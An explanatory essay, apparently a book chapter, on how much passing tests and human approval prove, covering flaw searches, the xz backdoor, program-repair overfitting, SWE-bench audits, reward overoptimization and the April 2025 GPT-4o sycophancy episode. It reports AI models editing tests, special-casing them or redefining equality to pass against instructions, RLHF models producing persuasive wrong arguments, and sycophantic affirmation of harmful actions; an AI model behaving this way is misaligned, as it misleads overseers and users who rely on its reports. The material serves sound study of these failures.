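Suppose a program either has a certain serious flaw or does not, and that a search would find the flaw with probability d if it were there. If the program is sound, the search always finds nothing, and if the program has the flaw, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − d. The likelihood ratio of silence in favour of a sound program is therefore

1 / (1 − d)

The ratio is 1.25 for a weak search with d = 20% and 10 for a strong one with d = 90%. The table starts from a 50% chance that the program is sound. The third row assumes that half of all possible flaws are invisible to all the weak searches, and that each of these searches finds 40% of the rest.

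| Searches that found nothing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the program is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One weak search | 1.25 | 56% |
| Ten independent weak searches | 9.3 | 90% |
| Ten weak searches with a shared blind spot | 2.0 | 67% |
| One strong search | 10 | 91% |

Enough weak checks can therefore catch a flaw between them, as Raymond hoped, but not a flaw that they all miss for the same reason. Fuzzing FFmpeg for another ten years with similar random files would have added very little.

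A stronger search can also show that people overrated earlier searches. Suppose reviewers have found 60 flaws in a program over twenty years, and users believe such scrutiny catches 95% of flaws. Then a new search finds 40 more old flaws. The reviewers had caught at most 60 of 100, so d was at most 60%. This also affects confidence in a second program that has a similar history but that nobody has yet searched in the new way. Users who assigned its twenty years of scrutiny a likelihood ratio of 20 for the absence of a particular flaw should now assign at most 2.5. If they started from even odds, their confidence that the flaw is absent should fall from 95% to at most 71%.

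Carlini and colleagues ran several AI models once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused a crash in about 250 to 275 cases. Mythos Preview caused about 600, including ten in which it took full control of the program. Even if Mythos Preview had found every possible crash, the earlier model would have found at most 45% of them, so its failure to find one had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.8.

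Two independent searches of the same program can also be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that its 30 are about half of all the flaws, or about 60 in total. Together the searches found 50, so both missed about 10. The true number missed is usually higher, because both searches tend to find the same easy flaws. Google and Anthropic could make this estimate for EDK II if they compared complete lists of what they found.

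### Old code after the new searches

The headlines about 27-year-old flaws do not show that old code is worse than new code. Much of the code in long-lived programs is old, so most of their flaws would be old even if age made no difference. Researchers also like to describe their oldest finds. The OpenBSD figures suggest that, with the methods of 2005, people could find fewer flaws per line in old code than in new code. Testing whether that still holds would mean searching both equally hard with the new methods and comparing the flaws per line. If most of the easily found flaws in old code have been fixed and the harder ones remain, a stronger search should narrow the gap.

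Defenders of old code can also reply that it will be more trustworthy once it has survived the new searches. The likelihood ratios support this if the search is thorough. Suppose OpenBSD has another flaw that one run in a thousand would find. If a thousand runs found nothing, the likelihood ratio would be only 2.7, as with the 1,000 test flights in the aircraft example. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 runs to reduce the chance of missing the flaw to 5%. At $20 a run, that would cost $60,000, which is cheap for an operating system that protects company networks but more than most volunteer projects can pay. The actual cost could be quite different, because each run concentrated on one file and the success rate is a guess based on a single flaw.

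A search makes code safer only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. A user who hears that an AI system has searched a program also needs to know whether the maintainers have fixed what it found.

Code that nobody has searched again has become riskier, even though it hasn't changed. A flaw that no attacker can find does little harm, which may be why so many old flaws never caused trouble. But attackers can use AI models too. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack the next morning. An old program now faces stronger attackers than before, and its record against weaker ones is little evidence of how well it will hold up.

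### The xz backdoor

The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg, PHP and EDK II were accidents, but in 2024 somebody deliberately added one to open-source software after spending more than two years building a record of good work.

The target was xz Utils, a set of tools for compressing files that nearly every Linux system includes. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same people, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. By 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions. The versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on many Linux machines over the internet.

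Good contributions are evidence of skill, but they are almost no evidence of honesty if a patient attacker would make them too. A long record can even count slightly against a contributor. Suppose 80% of attackers with a plan keep contributing for two years, but only 5% of honest newcomers do, because most lose interest or run out of time. Staying for two years then multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by 16. If one newcomer in 10,000 is an attacker, the chance rises to about one in 600. That is still low, and Collin had no particular reason to suspect a helpful colleague. But for software on millions of machines, it may be too high to let one person publish new versions unchecked.

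The attacker also hid the harmful code where reviewers had no reason to look, in what appeared to be damaged files for testing the compression. The instructions that activated it appeared only in the packages that Linux distributors download, so someone who read every line of the public code would not have seen how the backdoor worked.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the xz backdoor in late March 2024 while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that logins to his test machine took about half a second too long and used too much processor time, and he traced the delay to xz. The attacker had prepared for people who read the code, but the backdoor still slowed logins enough for Freund to notice. He published a warning before it had reached most stable versions of Linux.

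## Program patches: code accepted because it passes the tests

The xz attacker hid the harmful code on purpose, but a patch (a change to a program, usually to fix a fault) can also pass every check and still be wrong without any intent to deceive. This often happens when a computer tries one change after another and keeps the first that passes.

The check is usually a test suite, a fixed set of automatic tests that a program must pass to be accepted. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The suite rejects programs that give wrong results on those inputs but misses faults that appear only on others. Running it often takes minutes and costs almost nothing, whereas a careful review takes an experienced programmer's time.

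Automatic program repair uses the test suite to guide a search for a patch. GenProg, one of the first such systems, starts with a program that fails at least one test. It finds the lines that run during the failing test, then makes random changes there by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the program. It scores each version by the tests it passes, combines and alters the better ones, and stops when a version passes every test or time runs out.

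### The median of three numbers

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tried GenProg on homework from a beginners' programming course. One exercise asked for a function that returns the median, or middle, of three numbers. One student's version gave no answer when the first number was the largest and the second was the smallest.

GenProg tried to repair the program using six tests, only three of which had three different numbers. One of its patches removed a condition and added a rule that returns the third number if the second is smaller than the first. The table shows those three tests and the three other possible orders.

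| Input | Right answer | Student's program | GenProg's patch | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | None | 1 | Yes |
| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | No |

The patch passes all three tests, but it is wrong for two of the six orders, while the student's program was wrong for only one. (Both the patch and the student's program are right when two of the numbers are equal.) In another run, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number only if neither of the others is the median, and this patch is right for every order. Both patches pass the whole suite, so the test results don't show which one is right.

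### Patches that deleted the problem

GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 faults in real programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined these patches and those of two similar systems, AE and RSRepair.

| System | Faults tried | Reported as fixed | At least one patch really passes the tests | At least one patch is correct |
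|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

Most of the reported fixes did not produce correct output even for the test inputs. They were accepted because some tests checked only that the program had finished without signalling an error. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did produce correct output for those inputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. If a suite barely tests a feature, removing the feature can make the failing test pass without making any other test fail. Some of these deletions also created security flaws.

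Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 faults and correct patches for three, which was at least as good as the other systems. They also added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and when they reran GenProg on those faults, it produced no patches. The stronger tests ruled out the wrong patches, but GenProg's kind of search could rarely reach a correct one.

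Smith and colleagues had two independent test suites for each exercise, so they could search for patches with one and check them with the other. Of their 998 faulty student programs, 778 failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The median patch that passed every test used in the search passed only 75% of the other suite. Such patches overfit, meaning they fit the tests used to make them but not the wider task. Searching with more of the instructor's tests gave better patches. Students who fixed their own programs also overfitted, although they saw only how many tests they had passed, not the tests themselves.

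### Searching until something passes

A longer search gives wrong patches more chances to pass. Suppose an AI system works on 100 faults. It fixes 40 at the first attempt and cannot fix the other 60, but each wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing the tests. The system keeps trying on each fault until a patch passes or it runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed per fault | Correct patches | Wrong patches that pass | Share of passing patches that are correct | Likelihood ratio of passing |
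|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 97% | 50 |
| 10 | 40 | 11 | 78% | 5.5 |
| 50 | 40 | 38 | 51% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 52 | 43% | 1.2 |

The test suite is the same in every row, but passing it is strong evidence after one attempt and almost none after a hundred. Someone who sees only the final patch and its test results cannot tell which row applies. The same problem affects the best of many backtested trading strategies.

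Real systems also find some correct patches when they try again. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on 449 tasks in which two language models revised their patches after seeing the results of AI-written tests. The researchers then ran tests the models had not seen.

| Model | Passed the visible tests at first | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Passed the visible tests after revision | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
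|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (22%) | 251 | 64 (25%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33%) | 198 | 71 (36%) |

Revision increased the number of passing patches by 44 and the number of those that failed the hidden tests by 27. About three in five of the extra passes were therefore false, compared with about one in four before revision. Revision still produced about 17 more patches that passed both sets of tests, so it was useful to anyone who could check the results independently.

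Searching more widely can reduce the number of correct repairs. Wu and colleagues describe Fan Long and Martin Rinard's analysis of two later repair systems, SPR and Prophet. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the researchers widened the search to include more kinds of change, the systems sometimes found a wrong patch that passed the tests before reaching the correct one, and stopped there.

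### Audits of AI coding agents

AI coding agents read a problem report, explore the program, edit it and run tests. Developers have often compared them on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. After an agent submits its patch, the benchmark runs tests the agent has not seen, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for fairness.

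Hidden tests still miss faults if they cover too little. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches written by an early agent using GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three newer agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed for their fix. When they ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

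They also had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' own fix, and found differences in 260 patches. For example, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was set. One agent switched off the check whenever the option was set, so the program accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

A difference does not prove that a patch is wrong, because a problem often has several good solutions. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the problem report did not specify what the program should do. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all the passing patches were certainly wrong. Counting every undecided patch as wrong would raise this to about 31%.

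In a larger audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write stronger tests and applied them to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents of late 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, a program had to pass on a password as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so it accepted 25 patches that didn't convert other types to text.

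Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that for 53 tasks, some tests required details of the developers' own fix. They corrected or removed these tests. Using only the original tests for those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%. They also studied 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and the rest to smaller mistakes such as using the wrong type of data.

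### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Passing tests is weak evidence that code is readable or follows a project's conventions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to add them to the project. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for inconsistency between reviewers.

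To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who weren't told who wrote each patch, approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores.

Some rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected because they were badly written. METR's figure is therefore not an estimate of how many patches were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally have. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

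### Tests that correct patches fail

A suite can also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required details or features the task description did not mention. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but these flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of it.

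OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a required detail from the software's published release notes. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the developers' fixes. When a correct patch would normally fail the tests, a pass is evidence that the model was trained on the answer.

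OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The harder tasks did not come with stronger tests either. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of the Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16 points, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified.

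In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tests that no correct program could pass. In one version, they changed the expected answer in a single test so that it contradicted the task description. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so every pass meant a model had broken its instructions.

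GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one changed answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short programming exercises with one changed answer. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. These figures do not show how often a pass on an ordinary task is false, because a model can also pass an ordinary task by solving the problem.

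Instructions made a large difference. On short exercises with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under a looser prompt to 1% under a prompt with instructions to stop and report any faulty test. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting it stop and ask for a human reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

### Hidden and independent tests

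Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests, which reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero. The models then solved fewer ordinary tasks too, because programmers also use tests to work out what a program should do. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks, though they could still write code that recognized a test.

A developer can use tests both to guide the agent and to check its work independently by giving it some tests and keeping others for the end. Wu and colleagues point out that hidden tests stop being independent evidence once their results guide further changes, even if the agent learns only whether it passed. A team that tries fifty patches against the same hidden suite is using that suite to search for a patch that passes.

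Tests are also better evidence if someone other than the patch's author writes them. An agent that has misunderstood a problem can make the same mistake in its patch and its tests. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted small faults in code that agents had changed on SWE-bench Verified. The agents' own tests caught 68% of the faults, but the benchmark's tests or the earlier versions of the project's test files also caught most of those. Only about 5% of all the planted faults were caught by the agents' tests alone.

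Independent tests can remove many wrong patches. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, researchers generated random inputs and compared each patched program's results with those of the developers' fixed version. The tests caught 274 of 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. They also rejected 16 of 257 patches labelled correct, but closer inspection showed that ten of these were wrong and only six were false alarms. With the labels corrected, a correct patch was about 3.6 times as likely to pass the tests as a wrong one. This comparison isn't possible for a new fault, because the developers' fixed version doesn't exist yet.

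If the expected answers come from the faulty program instead, the tests can preserve the fault. In another experiment they review, a repair system used extra tests based on the faulty program's behaviour. These tests made patches less likely to break working features in 16 of 19 cases. For incomplete fixes, the tests helped in two cases and made the problem worse in two.

### Planting faults to test the tests

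Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches mistakes. A tool makes many copies of a working program, inserts one small fault in each and runs the suite on all of them. A fault that no test detects usually reveals a gap in the suite, although some changes don't affect what the program does. The tests must also be reliable, so *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) requires each new test to pass twice on the unchanged program before counting the faults it catches.

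In the median example, the correct program has a condition that returns the first number when it lies between a smaller second number and a larger third. If we delete that condition, all six tests still pass, so the suite has a gap. Adding a test with the numbers 6, 2 and 8 closes it. GenProg's wrong patch also fails this test, because it returns 8 instead of 6.

Yu and colleagues used a similar method but asked a language model to plant more realistic faults in the developers' fixes. The model wrote patches that passed the existing tests without properly solving the problem, then wrote tests to reject them. The table shows how much each stage added.

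| Stage | Tasks where new tests rejected a passing patch | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
| Tests added for code that no test had run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Tests added to catch planted faults | 251 | 14.6 points |

Making sure the tests ran all the relevant code helped only a little, because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result. Planting faults in the code revealed many more gaps in the tests. The whole process cost about $5 for each task in which it caught a wrong patch, but it had to start from the developers' own fix.

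### Reviewing a random sample

When nobody can review every patch, reviewers can check a random sample of those that passed to estimate how many are wrong. If they examine 50 and find 10 wrong, the best estimate is that 20% of the passing patches are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. If they examine 60 and find none wrong, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 5%. Both calculations require a random sample. OpenAI's 138 difficult tasks and Wang and colleagues' 77 suspicious patches were good places to look for problems, but the error rate in either group can't be applied directly to the whole benchmark.

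Reviewers make mistakes too. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments for each. All five agreed on only 118. A project that relies on one reviewer per patch should have a second person check some of the same patches to see how often the two reviewers disagree.

### What tests still catch

Even SWE-bench's incomplete tests rejected most of the wrong patches. Yu and colleagues studied 15,000 attempts by 30 agents. If the strengthened tests judged every patch correctly, 6,143 attempts were wrong, and the original tests had rejected 3,959 of them, or 64%. A correct patch was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to pass the original tests as a wrong one. Many agents also run a project's existing tests before they submit a patch, so those tests may have removed other wrong patches that these figures leave out.

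A patch that passes the same test suite can also be much more likely to be correct if it comes from a better source. Suppose the suite passes every correct patch and one in every 100 wrong ones. If a developer who understands the program writes a patch with a 70% chance of being correct, passing raises that chance to 99.6%. If a blind search produces one correct patch in every 10,000 candidates, a candidate that passes has only about a 1% chance of being correct. Qi and colleagues observed that suites good enough for human developers may not be good enough for automated search, and the difference in starting odds helps explain why.

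Today's AI agents resemble the developer much more than the blind search, since most of their patches on SWE-bench were correct. With 20% of passing patches wrong, a thorough review that costs $100 pays for itself if a wrong patch would cost more than $500.

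## AI answers: outputs selected by human approval

Developers can run tests on a patch, but most of what people ask AI systems for, such as advice, explanations and summaries, has no test suite. Developers rely instead on human approval, which filters outputs at two points.

Training is one way developers select AI answers by human approval. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

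The other is best-of-n selection, in which a system generates n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the user sees only one answer and usually doesn't know how many others the system discarded.

Normally, nobody has judged the particular answer the user sees. A reward model's score is a proxy for human approval, which is itself a proxy for quality.

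### What raters can see

In a few minutes, a rater who sees the prompt and the answers can judge whether an answer is clear, polite and relevant, and she can check simple facts. She usually can't tell whether a cited study exists unless she looks it up, or whether a program works on inputs she hasn't tried. If the answer is advice about a marriage or a career, she may never learn whether it was good, so she can approve of bad advice, as patients approved of useless remedies.

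In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note that developers often collect ratings from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each. The paper cites earlier studies in which people missed subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were confident, long or flattering.

### The best of n answers

Choosing from more answers can eventually give worse results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons and used these proxies to select answers.

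To measure how strongly selection changes a model's output, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable an answer is after selection than before. For best-of-n selection we can calculate it exactly if no two answers tie. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Selection multiplies that answer's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u for the best of n answers is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

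log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. Gao and colleagues call the square root of this divergence d, and found that

true quality = d(α − βd)

Quality is measured relative to the model's average answer. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset that rise. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

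Both constants depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the divergence for n = 10 is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so d is 1.18 and quality is 1.18 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.18) = 0.76. With the same constants, the divergence for n = 1,000 is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43 and quality is 2.43 × (1 − 0.3 × 2.43) = 0.66.

| Answers, n | Divergence | d | True quality | True quality if β were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
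| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 3.16 |

In this example, a user would be better off with the best of ten answers than with the best of 1,000, although the best of 1,000 scores higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

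Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual answers. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a high score would overstate quality on average, like a fund's measured edge, but a higher score would still mean higher expected quality.

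One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy chose "A sponge" from ten answers, a description of a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. The large model scored the tornado much lower than the sponge, but the pothole slightly higher. Its scores were thus imperfect too, and the formula describes only how far the two models diverge from each other, not from people.

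### Later tests of the formula

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used questions with known answers, so it did not need a model to judge true quality. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n selection peaked at 79.3% but was 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

They then subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that was unlike the model's typical ones. With n = 512 candidates, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer scored 22.1% on the reasoning tasks, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there.

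*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways quality can change as selection becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the divergence formula can overstate how much selection changes a model's output distribution when the model has few distinct answers. If a model has only ten equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 10, or 2.3, while the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000.

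For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. Over-selection also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, a larger n increasingly favours actions with overoptimistic scores.

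More human ratings improve quality, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, also using a large model in place of human raters, and found the best n for each. The largest gain in quality they could reach grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

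### Raters with three minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

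For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

| Task and training signal | Raters' decisions that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
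|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training. Even if they had approved every correct answer, they would have been at most 2.4 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before training, and at most 1.5 times as likely after it. For the programs, this upper limit fell from 3.4 to 2.1.

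After RLHF, the raters spent slightly more time on the programming task and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote, as patches tuned to a test suite can.

### When the reward model could check the story

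Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the stories, so they could reward arguments for being persuasive but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

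They then gave the full stories to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training with general human preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the evidence therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

The original researchers defend their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the same critique. They say they withheld the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long articles, and that many companies cut long texts during training.

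The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters, so ordinary RLHF may still have this effect in other settings. The two sets of results are consistent if training for approval favors accuracy when the judge can see the evidence and persuasiveness when the judge cannot. Wen and colleagues' results support this explanation, because when they rewarded correctness instead of approval, accuracy improved and the model's remaining mistakes misled raters far less often.

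### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

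OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of each change.

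Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and in an A/B test with a small group of users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Training had already rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, so the A/B test was close to applying the same filter twice, and a good result added little evidence of quality.

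Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They had not been looking specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The test results were good, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Over the next two days, OpenAI saw from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI was concerned about users' mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

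The testers' unease was useful because they judged the model by a different standard. They had studied how OpenAI wanted it to behave, whereas the users in the A/B test were judging whether they liked its answers.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

The GPT-4o episode suggests a simple explanation of sycophancy: people prefer flattery, and training teaches models to provide it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested the first claim in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three collections of human ratings. They used a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user, then compared the scores of preferred and rejected answers.

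| Source of ratings | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Raters in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made moral claims that the scoring model judged invalid, the more agreeable answer won more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, while in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often. The preference therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they receive.

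Even a weak preference can have a large effect if training keeps selecting for it. Among the Chatbot Arena pairs that differed in agreement, the more agreeable answer won about 1.43 times as often as it lost. If each of five rounds of training multiplied the odds of an agreeable answer by 1.43, its share would rise from 50% to 86%. Real training may amplify the preference more slowly than in my calculation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification mathematically. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes the result, training makes a model more agreeable if its agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards.

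Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models not yet trained on instructions or human preferences already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and did so more if the claim came from a professor. But when a user simply objected to an answer, those models mostly kept it, while every later version gave in more often. Later training therefore seems to make models back down more often, although it includes more than human ratings.

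*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In its experiments, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict.

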